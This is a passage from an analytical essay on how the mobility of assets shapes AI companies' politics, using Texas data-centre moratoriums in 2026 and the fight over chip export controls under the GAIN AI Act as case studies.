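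Some of a company's staff may refuse to move. A finished data centre needs very few technicians, so staff do little to tie a cloud provider to a particular site. Research groups are easier to relocate or close than data centres. Microsoft, for example, shut an AI laboratory in Shanghai in 2025. Sales staff have to follow the customers. Amazon's cloud division had over 60,000 people working on customer relations in 2023, about half of its employees.

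### Do fixed assets make companies court the state?

Tan and Thelen, both at MIT, argue that the shift into data centres has changed the industry's politics. Platform companies such as Uber and Airbnb own few physical assets, so they could move operations to wherever taxes were lower or laws more favourable, which Tan and Thelen call venue arbitrage. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since spent heavily on data centres, which a government can tax or regulate and the companies cannot move. They therefore have good reason to accommodate the government. Tan and Thelen describe the result as a "techno-nationalist alliance", in which the state speeds up construction at home and uses export controls against foreign competitors, and the companies support its national goals.

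These owners ally with the state, which seems to contradict Boix's prediction that owners of fixed wealth resist it. The two are compatible if the company allies with one part of the state to escape another. In the United States, the federal government has offered that kind of help. Chen's *The Big AI State* describes executive orders that let data-centre projects bypass environmental analysis, offers of federal land, and attempts to block state and local regulation of AI. When a project skips the environmental analysis, residents lose one of their chances to object. Colombia's landowners made a similar bargain at the expense of the municipalities.

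The evidence for the alliance is better than the evidence that fixed assets caused it. Tan and Thelen show that capital spending at Amazon, Microsoft and Google rose sharply when each company adopted the cloud business, so the companies own much more physical capital than they used to. But Amazon began renting out servers in 2006, and technology executives still openly challenged Donald Trump's policies during his first term. They turned towards him around the 2024 election. Fixed assets may change a company's politics only once they are large enough, but Tan and Thelen don't say how large.

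Some companies with few data centres of their own also moved closer to the Trump administration. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, urged other executives to oppose Trump's immigration policies in 2017 and later joined the president in promoting Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres. OpenAI had mostly relied on Microsoft's data centres until then, so it had more reason to want help with future sites than to fear for existing ones. Palantir, a data-analysis company with large federal contracts, uses cloud providers' data centres and has none of its own, so something else must explain its closeness to the government.

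Tan and Thelen's example of the new nationalism is Microsoft's retreat from China, where it closed its Shanghai laboratory and cut off services to universities. The retreat fits the claim that Microsoft now puts its home government first, but it provides little evidence about immovable assets, because laboratories and service contracts are among the easiest things to withdraw.

Tan and Thelen add fixed assets to the usual explanations, such as fear of reprisal and anger at the Biden administration's technology policies. Fear of reprisal is hard to separate from their own explanation, since a company with more property within the government's reach has more to fear. Comparing companies with similar federal contracts but different amounts of fixed capital would be more convincing than the history of three very large companies that have a lot of both.

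### The next data centre

Much of the cloud providers' wealth is not yet tied to any place, because they are about to spend it on new data centres. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the *Financial Times*, puts the capital spending of Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet at $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier. The total for 2026 could reach $740 billion. Amazon alone forecasts $220 billion, and its chief executive expects "meaningfully more" in 2027, according to FBC News' *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years*. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.16 trillion for all hyperscalers in 2027.

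The companies can also postpone their spending, which is the power Lindblom described. In July 2026, they indicated that they might slow down if necessary, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*.

In May 2025, the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, China had about 14 percent, and the European Union had less than 5 percent. Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

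To find out what determines where companies build, Phillips-Robins and colleagues, at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, modelled the finances of one hypothetical data centre in ten countries. The data centre draws 100 megawatts, which is large but well below the biggest projects. A hyperscaler builds it on open land with its own cash, rents out Nvidia's GB200 chips at an initial $10 an hour, keeps them busy 70 percent of the time and replaces them every four years. The model adds up 12 years of cash flows and a final value, discounting both at about 6 percent a year after inflation. Revenue is the same in every country. The American data centre is worth about $10 billion, and various setbacks reduce that as follows.

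| Change to a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States | Loss of lifetime value |
| --- | --- |
| Opening 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Opening six months late | $353 million |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers paying 60 percent of it | $172 million |

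Delay costs so much because money received later is worth less. At a discount rate of 6 percent a year, $10 billion that arrives a year late is worth 10 ÷ 1.06, or $9.43 billion. The loss is $570 million, close to the figure in the table. The six-month figure is more than half the one-year figure because the model discounts in whole years, so its results change in jumps. Electricity matters less than one might expect because it costs less than 5 percent of the centre's annual revenue in the main scenario.

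The comparison between countries also puts an upper limit on σ for a data centre that nobody has started building. The United States ranks second of the ten, behind the United Arab Emirates, before any allowance for war in the Gulf. If building in the United States is delayed by a year, it loses about 5.5 percent of its value and also falls behind Finland, Canada and India. Each of these four countries must therefore offer at least 94.5 percent of the American value without the delay. An owner who builds in one of them instead loses at most 5.5 percent, so σ is 0.055 or less, compared with something like 0.47 for a centre that already exists.

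I would not extrapolate far from that number, because Finland may have room for a 100-megawatt data centre but not for one fifty times the size.

### Why delay matters more than tax

Losing the tax incentives costs an owner about as much as opening six months late, so a one-year moratorium on construction would be considerably worse than losing the incentives. If companies spend on politics in proportion to what they stand to lose, they should fight moratoriums and slow permits harder than they fight taxes. They should also be willing to pay for new power lines or give up a tax break in return for a quick decision.

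This applies before the centre opens. Afterwards, a construction moratorium does the centre no direct harm and might help it by keeping competitors out. Its owner should then worry about property taxes, electricity charges and limits on operation.

The loss from delay also depends on how much territory a moratorium covers. If one county stops construction for a year and the company has an equally good site in the next county, it loses only what it has already spent on the first site, plus the cost of switching. A national moratorium could cost it the full $543 million, or the cost of going abroad if that is lower. This suggests hyperscalers will tolerate moratoriums in a few towns but fight hard when a whole state or country considers one.

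Delay probably hurts neoclouds more than the model implies, because the model assumes that the owner pays with its own cash. A company that has borrowed must pay interest on a site that earns nothing, and it may lose its financing. The damage is smaller when the chips arrive at the end of construction, as they usually do, because most of the money is not yet tied up. Developers have another reason to hurry, because a delay to a data centre also delays their AI models.

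Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to build faster, so the result suits their recommendations. Many of their inputs are also guesses about private contracts. Revenue is the most uncertain input and the most important. A 5 percent rise in steady revenue adds about 8.5 percent to the data centre's value, more than twice the Emirates' advantage over the United States. A company therefore has far more at stake when deciding whether to obey a market-based rule or leave the market than when choosing between two building sites.

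### What mobility predicts for each kind of firm

Contracts can give a firm a stake in property it doesn't own. SB Energy, owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, plans to build and own a campus in Ohio with 8 gigawatts of computing capacity for OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) reports that Nvidia will be the only chip supplier and has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion. NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* describes a 20-year commitment that covers parts of the lease and power payments and a minimum value for the site. OpenAI has promised to repay anything Nvidia has to pay out, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings*. Nvidia and OpenAI, whose main products can easily cross borders, will therefore have an interest in how Ohio treats the site until the late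 2040s.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design chips and train models, so each belongs in several rows of the table below. Even Nvidia is on the list of 36 large model providers from which *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) began its search for links between AI companies. Which row is relevant for such a firm depends on the rule. If a rule helps one part of the business and hurts another, mobility does not clearly predict whether the firm will support the rule.

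The table treats mobility as the only factor, leaving out rivalry, dependence on government and owners' convictions. It also has no column for limits on the government's own use of AI, and mobility can't be used to predict owners' positions on those limits.

| Kind of firm | Main assets | Site-based rules for data centres | Safety duties on models | Export controls on chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
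| Chip designers | Unsold chips and future sales | Weak resistance, stronger where the firm has guaranteed a site | Weak resistance | Strongest resistance, because the rule takes away the chips' mobility |
| Hyperscalers | Data centres in many places and large budgets for new ones | Strong resistance to burdens on existing sites and to delays across a whole state or country; threats to build elsewhere | Weak resistance from the cloud business | Moderate resistance, mainly over chips for their data centres abroad |
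| Neoclouds | Fewer sites, with loans against the chips | Strongest resistance, above all to delay | Weak resistance | Moderate resistance if they plan to expand abroad |
| Model developers | Weights, staff and leased capacity | Resistance to delay, growing with the length of their leases | Threats to leave if the duty depends on the firm's location; bargaining over the text if it depends on where the model is sold | Weak resistance, unless they need chips in foreign data centres |

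## Texas data centres and the 2026 election

The mobility theory should predict companies' positions well in Texas, where the dispute was over site-based rules for buildings that nobody can move. In autumn 2025 the state's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, helped to unveil the first Stargate campus, in Abilene, and hinted that later projects would be far larger, according to Post-Register's *What's happening around the state*. A year later he lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to stop approving new data centres. By then Abbott had also imposed restrictions. The theory predicts that hyperscalers will resist a statewide delay and that neoclouds will resist it even more, but most of these companies publicly said they agreed with Abbott.

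### Why builders chose Texas

Texas has plenty of land, a deregulated electricity market and its own grid, and builders can negotiate large power deals there, as The Daily Upside's *The Lone Star State of Data Centers After Historic Texas Midterms* explains. Natural gas is so abundant in West Texas that its price at the main hub fell below zero on 118 of the first 131 trading days of 2026, meaning drillers were paying people to take it, according to Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze*. The state also gives data centres a sales tax break that now costs it more than $1 billion a year.

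Permission was also easy to get. The Texas Tribune found that builders planned to put more than half of their Texas data centres outside any town, where the only local government is a county with little power to refuse them. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Cully Cavness, a co-founder of Crusoe, the company building the Abilene campus, called Texas "one of the best and easiest places" for such projects. By the election, Texas accounted for about a quarter of the AI construction planned in the United States, according to a CNN figure cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026).

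### Two pauses and an election

Abbott changed course in June 2026. In Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026), dated 10 June, he told regulators to make data centres pay for the electrical infrastructure they needed. On 3 August he halted new grid connections until the grid's operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), had audited every data centre that wanted one. Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) put the connection requests at 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand. About 90 percent of that was for data centres.

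The August halt did not cover every data centre. ERCOT said it could refuse only connections of 75 megawatts or more, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026). A builder with its own power plant didn't need a connection at all, so Chevron could carry on planning a gas plant in Reeves County that will supply Microsoft with 2.67 gigawatts without using the grid. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) suggested that developers in a hurry consider alternatives of this kind.

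On 21 September, Abbott ordered the state's environmental agency to issue no permits for data-centre projects. The order also affected off-grid projects, because they still needed air permits for their power plants (National Law Review, *Governor Abbott Orders TCEQ to Pause All Permit Issuance*, 2026). An automated system nevertheless kept issuing construction permits for a month. The agency later suspended the permits of 17 data centres that had received them this way, according to Hawking's *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* (2026).

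Hinojosa called for a full moratorium in July. She said her opponent's version was a scam that he would probably lift right after the election. She beat him on 3 November, and he lifted it within two weeks. According to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, his office told the environmental agency on Friday 13 November that ERCOT had finished gathering information about effects on communities. The agency resumed issuing permits on Monday 16 November.

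CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says* dates the start of the permit pause to October, but it began in September. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* describes the audit as complete, but ERCOT had only collected the answers, which came from 93 percent of 465 projects. It plans to report its findings on 10 December.

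### Rules proposed for 2027

Hinojosa takes office on 19 January. An environmental policy analyst quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) says she can probably extend the pause on her own authority. But she needs the legislature to end the tax breaks and to give communities a say over where data centres are built. Democrats won the House, while Republicans kept the Senate.

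The Senate may not put up much resistance to new rules for data centres. On 12 November Senator Charles Perry filed SB 338 with 15 joint authors, which Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* counts as a majority of the chamber. The bill would set rules on cooling, water reporting, grid use and tax abatements from 1 September 2027. Abbott had already asked to repeal the sales-tax break, and other lawmakers want towns to publish their agreements with data-centre companies. Hinojosa also wants builders to hire union labour and stop using non-disclosure agreements.

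A moratorium that starts on 19 January and ends with the legislative session in May would last a little over four months. If Hinojosa kept it in place until SB 338 took effect, it would last more than seven months.

### What can still be stopped

Much of the 474 gigawatts of projected demand will never materialise. The chairman of the state's utility commission said so in June, and developers sometimes file several requests for a single data centre. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* reports a better guide, an estimate by the research firm Modo Energy that separates projects by how far they have progressed.

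| Stage of project | Gigawatts | Effect of a halt to new permits | What the owner loses by leaving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under construction | 25 | None directly | Most of what it has spent on the building and power supply |
| Permitted | 4.6 | None, if the state honours existing permits | The permit, the design work and any deposits |
| Announced, or with only grid studies submitted | 90 | Stops the project until the halt ends | Deposits and some preparation |

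The last row accounts for three-quarters of this capacity. The distribution is similar when counting projects instead of power. Axios' *The best and worst states for AI data centers* (2026) lists 157 projects under construction and 651 announced, in addition to 212 that were operating in 2024.

Developers in the last row would lose little by going elsewhere. To stay in ERCOT's first round of grid studies, most large projects had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July, ten days before Abbott's halt. Under draft rules described in National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), a project that withdraws must pay the utility's costs and gets back only 20 percent of the remaining security. A 750-megawatt project would post $37.5 million and could forfeit $30 million. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, plans a computing complex with a gas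 plant of about that size at Starbase, in the far south of the state. The complex's early phases will cost around $24 billion, and $30 million is about an eighth of 1 percent of that.

Once a data centre is built, its owner loses bargaining power with the state, because the owner will accept any new charge that costs less than abandoning the site. Writers on foreign investment call this the obsolescing bargain. Texas already requires newly connected large electricity users to accept disconnection in a grid emergency, and it could later take away tax breaks or charge more for water.

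The public's new bargaining power has limits. Hinojosa has said she doesn't think she can stop projects that already have approval, so the law protects owners at the point when their own threats stop working. A town can also come to rely on its data centre. The builders had delivered six of the eight buildings at Abilene by September, and Oracle's representatives say the city will collect about $30 million a year from the campus even after a tax abatement. But average rent in the city has risen by nearly 50 percent in a year, so tenants and the city treasurer might want different things from the next negotiation.

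### Praise for the audit

At least 43 companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, publicly supported Abbott's audit within two weeks of the August halt. Office of the Texas Governor (2026) included Anthropic in a list of companies that it said would comply, and another list four days later included CoreWeave.

Developers could comply with the audit easily. It covered noise, water, tax breaks and ownership, but regulators admitted to a House committee that they had no explicit authority over these "community impact" items and would rely on voluntary statements from developers. *Data Center Industry Responds in Wake of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (Warner and Thornton, 2026) describes the hearing. Jim Henson, who directs the Texas Politics Project, called the exchange performative. Hinojosa argued that when regulated companies welcome rules, it means the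 rules were written for them.

She may be right, but dependence on government would produce the same praise. A company waiting for Abbott's regulators to connect its data centre had reason to flatter him whatever it thought of the audit. The companies' motives will be easier to judge in January. If they praise a stricter moratorium from Hinojosa as warmly as they praised Abbott's, the content of the rules probably matters less to them than who is in office.

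Several also offered money. Amazon (2026) said it pays in full for its own energy infrastructure and had signed the White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Meta said it pays to connect its data centres to the grid, and announced a fund for water and energy infrastructure, educators and first responders, according to Texas Standard. Such offers make sense for owners who would lose more from a year's delay than from the end of their tax breaks. They are also less generous than they sound, because Senate Bill 6, a state law signed in 2025, already makes large users pay for most of the grid upgrades they need.

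The industry also prepared to lobby. The law firm Holland & Knight, where Warner and Thornton work, set up a Texas Data Center Association to represent companies in the coming legislative session. The chairman of the utility commission had said the audit's results would shape legislation, so the friendly replies to the audit were also an early part of that lobbying.

### Lawsuits, campaign money and rushed permits

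A developer used legal pressure to overturn a moratorium on new data centres in Hill County, south of Dallas. The county's commissioners approved the one-year moratorium in May after hours of complaints from residents, according to Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026). They rescinded it on 4 June and substituted a checklist of requirements. Goldenstein (2026), in *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*, reports that they gave way after a lawsuit, whereas Kern writes that the developer only threatened one. The top official of Taylor County, where most of Abilene lies, said that counties cannot pass a moratorium without the state's permission and that his county would probably lose a similar case.

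This is closer than the lobbying to what Boix meant by resistance, because the dispute was over whether the county had the right to decide. It also doesn't fit the expectation that owners will tolerate a moratorium in one county and concentrate on fighting a statewide one. A developer that has already secured land in Hill County would have to start again to use a site in the next county, and it is easier to defeat a county than a governor.

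Musk spent the most on the election. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, writing for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, put his spending on Texas races at $224 million. Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, says $158 million of his money promoted Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the US Senate. If both figures are right, about 70 percent went to a Senate race, and US senators don't decide Texas permits. Musk also supported Abbott, and SpaceX has a great deal at stake in Texas, but the spending is poor evidence of his views on data-centre rules. Paxton and Abbott both lost.

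The clearest sign that AI companies were worried about new rules came after the vote. In *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*, Thomas (2026) describes SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic as racing to get permits and build before the rules arrive. By Thomas's count, regulators approved 2.9 gigawatts of gas plants for data centres within days of restarting permit approvals, including SpaceX's plant at Starbase.

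Hinojosa's most immediate threat is to projects without permits, which helps explain why companies are rushing to sink money into a state whose next governor campaigned against them. A company that gets its permit in December avoids the moratorium but exposes itself to any taxes and charges the legislature imposes later. The obsolescing bargain implies that this exposure should deter companies from investing, but the rush suggests that they fear delay more.

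The permits are lawful, and Abbott remains governor until 19 January. But they let owners act before Hinojosa can carry out the promise she won the election on, which goes further than arguing against it. Acting early may also backfire. Analysts at TD Cowen, an investment bank, expect the late permits to strengthen demands that Hinojosa take a firm stand, making an early deal with developers less likely.

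### Did anyone leave?

No Texas project appears to have moved to another state. The nearest case is Diode Ventures, which cancelled a planned data centre in Henderson County, in East Texas, on 23 July. Abbott announced that the project had fallen short of his standards. The company blamed his tougher stance on rural development (Huff, 2026, *Data center company decides not to build in East Texas*). There is no report of it building a replacement elsewhere.

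Threats to build elsewhere were more common. The morning after the election, Musk wrote that data centres in space were "looking pretty appealing right now". Jagran's *नई गवर्नर के सख्त नियमों से पहले SpaceX का बड़ा कदम* reports that the head of ERock, which sells generators to data centres, said Arkansas, Oklahoma and West Virginia would welcome projects if Texas became too strict. An analyst at Modo Energy suggested that neoclouds might push harder on their projects on the Midwest and California grids.

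That last form of exit would be hard to detect, because a neocloud with sites planned in Texas and Illinois can build in Illinois first and never announce that it has left Texas. Three or four months is also too short for much evidence to appear. So far, owners have reacted to the restrictions mostly by leaving the grid or speeding up. SpaceX, whose founder left California for Texas in 2021 to avoid regulation, is trying to build more in Texas.

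### Share prices on 4 November

On the day after the election, shares in the neoclouds CoreWeave and IREN fell 9.9 percent and 11.2 percent, while Alphabet rose 3.3 percent, Amazon 6.1, Meta 1.4 and Microsoft 6.7. This is roughly the order one would expect if voters pose the greatest threat to owners that are indebted and tied to a few sites.

This is a rough test, because investors who sold CoreWeave shares that Wednesday could have been reacting to the news from Texas, to Democrats taking control of Congress, or to both. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, wrote that the change in Congress would create "major hurdles" for AI legislation. He expected delays to the 800 to 1,000 data centres planned across the country and thought that 10 percent would now never be built.

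Other share prices are mixed evidence on whether investors were reacting to Texas in particular. Two makers of cooling equipment for data centres fell more than CoreWeave did, Vertiv by 12.9 percent and Modine by 21.4 percent. Their customers are not all in Texas, so investors probably expected less data-centre construction in general. But over the following days the Texas power producer Vistra lost 19 percent and Sterling Infrastructure, a builder based near Houston, lost 32 percent, while CoreWeave's loss grew to almost 19 percent.

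The companies differ in more than how easily they can move their assets. Alphabet and Meta sell advertising, and Amazon runs shops, so gains in their other businesses could easily hide a drop in the value of their data centres. CoreWeave has little other business, and it has heavy debts. IREN fits the theory slightly less well. It has projects in West Texas and secured a grid connection early, as Inside Climate News' *Data centers are building their own gas power plants in Texas* described in 2025. A moratorium on new sites ought to make a connected site more valuable. Perhaps investors cared more about the sites IREN had yet to build.

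A better test would compare neoclouds with similar debts, some with Texas projects and some without, but it would still measure only how much investors expected owners to lose. As far as the reports show, CoreWeave's shares fell the most of the six companies' that week, but in August the company had promised to comply like everybody else.

### Local ballot measures

Voters elsewhere decided on data centres directly. Slade and colleagues count 47 local measures in ten states that day, 21 of them in Ohio. They report in one place that all but one had passed, with eight still being counted, and in another that 44 of the 47 had passed. These figures would be consistent if the first is an earlier tally, with 38 passed and one failed, and six of the remaining eight then passed.

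Across all the measures, 77 percent of 265,967 votes favoured restrictions. The measures averaged fewer than 5,700 votes each, so most were in small places, probably ones where opponents of a project had already organised. But broader surveys found similar results. In a national exit poll, 76 percent opposed a new data centre in their community, and in a University of Houston poll in October, 79 percent of likely Texas voters supported limits on the number built in the state.

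The local measures are better evidence of what voters think about data centres than Hinojosa's victory, since people choose a governor for many reasons. But they are weaker checks, because a company that loses a vote in one Ohio town can try the next one, whereas a Texas moratorium would close every county to it at once. Texans also had less choice about how to act, because Hill County had tried to act locally and failed, which left the governor and the legislature.

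### Electricity bills or AI power?

This can be read as a dispute about land and electricity that happens to involve AI. Hinojosa's proposals deal with power bills, water, tax breaks and local consent, and none of them limits what a model may do or who may use it. A developer that covered its own costs, found its own water and won local consent could presumably train any model it liked. Abbott's audit covered cryptocurrency mines as well as data centres. TechRadar's *‘I hate the way they are taking advantage of Texas’* reports that Hinojosa told CNN after the election that she did not hate data centres, only the way they were "taking advantage of Texas".

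The reply is that large models can't be trained or run without a building to house the computers, so whoever controls the building has some control over the AI. Gina Hinojosa sometimes argued in these terms. In her campaign's *Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), she spoke of communities "powerless against these global corporations", and a month earlier she had complained that the richest men in the world owned the data centres. Some voters were also concerned about AI itself. In one exit poll, 67 percent of respondents said AI would hurt society.

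Both readings are partly right, but the case for seeing a check on AI is much weaker. A halt in one state checks AI only if less compute gets built overall, and it may just move construction elsewhere. Brandt Vermillion of Modo Energy thinks that if Hinojosa stops only projects without permits, the supply of chips will limit construction in Texas more than she does. Chips that a stalled Texas project can't use can go to a finished building in another state. Analysts at Jefferies, an investment bank, likewise expected her to raise the cost of building in Texas more than she reduced the amount built. Higher costs could still change who builds. Vermillion expects tax abatements to become harder to get, which a well-funded hyperscaler could survive more easily than a smaller developer. A vote against the power of large technology companies might therefore leave them with a larger share of the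 data centres.

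## Chip designers against cloud providers over export law

Most of the big AI companies took the same public position in Texas. They split over chip exports in 2025, when Nvidia fought a bill in Congress that two of its biggest customers, the cloud providers Microsoft and Amazon, supported. If owners want to keep their assets mobile, we would expect chip designers to resist export controls most and cloud providers to resist them moderately. The designers did resist, but the cloud providers' support needs explaining.

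### American buyers first

The bill was the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act. It covered sales of advanced chips to about two dozen "countries of concern", mainly China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Chip companies could sell to them only after serving American customers.

The House version, U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), sets out the procedure. Suppose Nvidia wanted to sell 10,000 chips to a Chinese company. It would have to announce the sale and give American buyers at least 15 days to ask for the chips. If an American cloud provider wanted 4,000 of them on the same terms, Nvidia would have to give it preference, as long as the cloud provider took real steps to complete the purchase within 15 business days. Even if nobody came forward, Nvidia would have to certify that it had no backlog of American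 orders for those chips or comparable ones, and that it did not expect the sale to create one in the next 12 months. Otherwise the Commerce Department would have to refuse the export licence.

The bill also made it easier for American companies to equip data centres abroad. A "trusted United States person" could ship chips without individual licences to countries that were not of concern, as long as it kept ownership and control of the chips. A trusted cloud provider could therefore fill its own data centre in the Middle East but couldn't sell the chips to a local company. To qualify, a firm had to meet security standards, pass a yearly audit or attestation, limit ownership from countries of concern to 10 percent, and keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. Hyperscalers could easily meet the last condition, which excluded any neocloud with most of its computing power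 abroad.

### Who wanted the bill

Microsoft supported the bill publicly, while officials at Amazon's cloud unit told Senate staff privately that they did too, according to Mint.

| Firm | Position | What it stood to gain | What it stood to lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Publicly for | Priority over Chinese buyers, and fewer licences for data centres abroad | Little |
| Amazon | Privately for | The same | Little, beyond friction with Nvidia and the White House |
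| Anthropic | For | Less computing power for Chinese competitors | Little |
| Nvidia and other chip companies | Against | Little | Some Chinese sales, and the freedom to choose customers |
| Google and Meta | No position | Fewer licences for data centres abroad | Little |

*The White House Risks Squandering Its Own AI Leadership* (Fedasiuk, 2025) points out that Chinese customers often pay more than American hyperscalers and bargain less hard. The bill could also have lowered the price Nvidia got from them. A foreign buyer has less reason to negotiate seriously if an American company can take the chips at the last minute, and the public notice would reveal the deal to Nvidia's foreign competitors.

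Nvidia said it never deprived American customers to serve others, so the bill addressed a shortage that did not exist. If that was true, few Americans would have used their right to buy first, and the bill would have done little to Nvidia beyond adding paperwork and weakening its bargaining position. If chips were scarce, Nvidia could have sold the same chips to Americans on the same terms. A long shortage was the greater danger, because the backlog test could have kept Nvidia out of China for years. Chip companies also feared that the bill would lead to more restrictions.

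Anthropic's support is harder to explain by commercial interest. A developer gains when its Chinese competitors have fewer chips, but Google and Meta, which also train models, said nothing. Anthropic generally supports export restrictions, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared selling such chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Conviction probably mattered, but Anthropic had less to lose than a chip designer, so its support doesn't show whether it would take the same position if it stood to lose more.

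### Scarce chips or easier licences?

The simplest explanation of the cloud providers' support is that they wanted more chips and fewer delays in getting licences. There is better evidence that they wanted fewer delays than that they wanted more chips. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) quotes executives of both companies on what was limiting them that autumn. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said the company had been short of space or power rather than chips. Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, also thought power might be the bottleneck, though he expected that it could become chips later. The right to buy chips first may therefore have appealed to both companies as insurance against a later shortage.

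Both companies had waited for licences to send chips abroad, and Mint reports that the exemption won them over. Microsoft had good reason to want it, because its foreign business depended on those licences. The company planned to invest $15.2 billion in the United Arab Emirates between 2023 and the end of the decade. Its first licences there under the second Trump administration nearly tripled its computing power in the country, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*.

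A licence exemption is a form of mobility because it lets an owner move chips across borders more freely. The bill would have increased mobility for the cloud providers and reduced it for Nvidia, and each side took the position that favoured its own mobility. This suggests that companies value mobility, which is different from Boix's claim that owners of mobile wealth have less to fear from voters.

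Boix's mechanism fails here because American law can still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States. The bill required licences for "export, reexport, or in-country transfer", so a sale to a Chinese company from a warehouse in Singapore would have needed the same permission as a sale from California, and Nvidia could avoid the rule only by selling to a different buyer.

Google's silence fits neither explanation well. It runs data centres in many countries and could have used the exemption. It designs many of its own AI chips, so the right to buy Nvidia's was worth less to it, but it would still have needed licences to send its own chips to some places. The White House's opposition to the bill gave every company a reason to keep quiet. That may be why Amazon supported the bill only in private, but it doesn't explain why Google stayed silent when Microsoft spoke up.

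### The H200 decision

On 9 October 2025 the Senate voted 77 to 20 to pass its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence law, which included the GAIN AI Act. The House version left it out (Pagano, Rickhoff and colleagues 2025, *House/Senate Advance AI Provisions Via NDAA, Kicking Off Conference Process*). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had been urging Senate Republicans to drop the measure since September. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, visited Washington in early December, and lawmakers then left the measure out of the final defence bill. Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* describes this as a loss for Microsoft and Amazon as well as for the GAIN AI Act's sponsors.

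On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and AMD its MI325X, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 was far more powerful than the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall just below the earlier export limits. The Commerce Department put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. Officials would now consider licence applications case by case instead of presuming refusal.

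The new rule included part of the bill that the White House had just defeated. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters to certify that the United States has enough of the chips and that production for China will not divert manufacturing capacity. But it gives American buyers no right to claim a particular shipment, and it leaves the decision with the executive branch.

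The rule also capped each chip's sales to China at half its American sales. China could still have bought nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, about twice what its own factories were expected to make in 2026, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026). The Chinese government was less eager than Nvidia had hoped. It told Chinese technology companies to pause their orders, and later approved some purchases with conditions. By its earnings call in November, Nvidia had stopped selling H200s in China.

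The 25 percent share gave the government a financial interest in allowing the sales it was deciding on. In the exit and voice game, such an interest makes a government more willing to give in.

### What Nvidia spent

Nvidia's spending on federal lobbying rose from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, and its number of lobbyists grew from 4 to 34, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. Most of the increase came in 2025, since Mint puts the 2024 figure at $640,000. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, spent $1.8 million in 2025, including $250,000 on outside firms. CBS News describes a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million, which presumably covers more than one year, since the two 2025 figures add up to less than $7 million.

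The association's money may have benefited Nvidia more than the other members. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, sits on the association's board, and a former association official told CBS News that Nvidia overruled even statements acknowledging the government's security concerns. Nvidia says Teter engages in "respectful back-and-forth" on issues critical to the company.

The spending is small compared with the sales at stake. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China and the surrounding region in the three months to October 2026. At that rate, $5 million is less than five hours of sales, which gives a company like Nvidia almost no reason to spend less.

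Disclosure forms also leave out much of a company's influence. Huang speaks to Trump often, and two people familiar with Teter's contacts told CBS News that he sometimes called Commerce Department leaders several times a day. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has drawn attention to a reported $25 million gift from Nvidia towards the White House ballroom, made months before the H200 approval. That would be about five times the company's declared lobbying spending for 2025. The timing doesn't prove that the gift bought the approval, which also matched the policy Sacks had been advocating.

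### Do controls build up Huawei?

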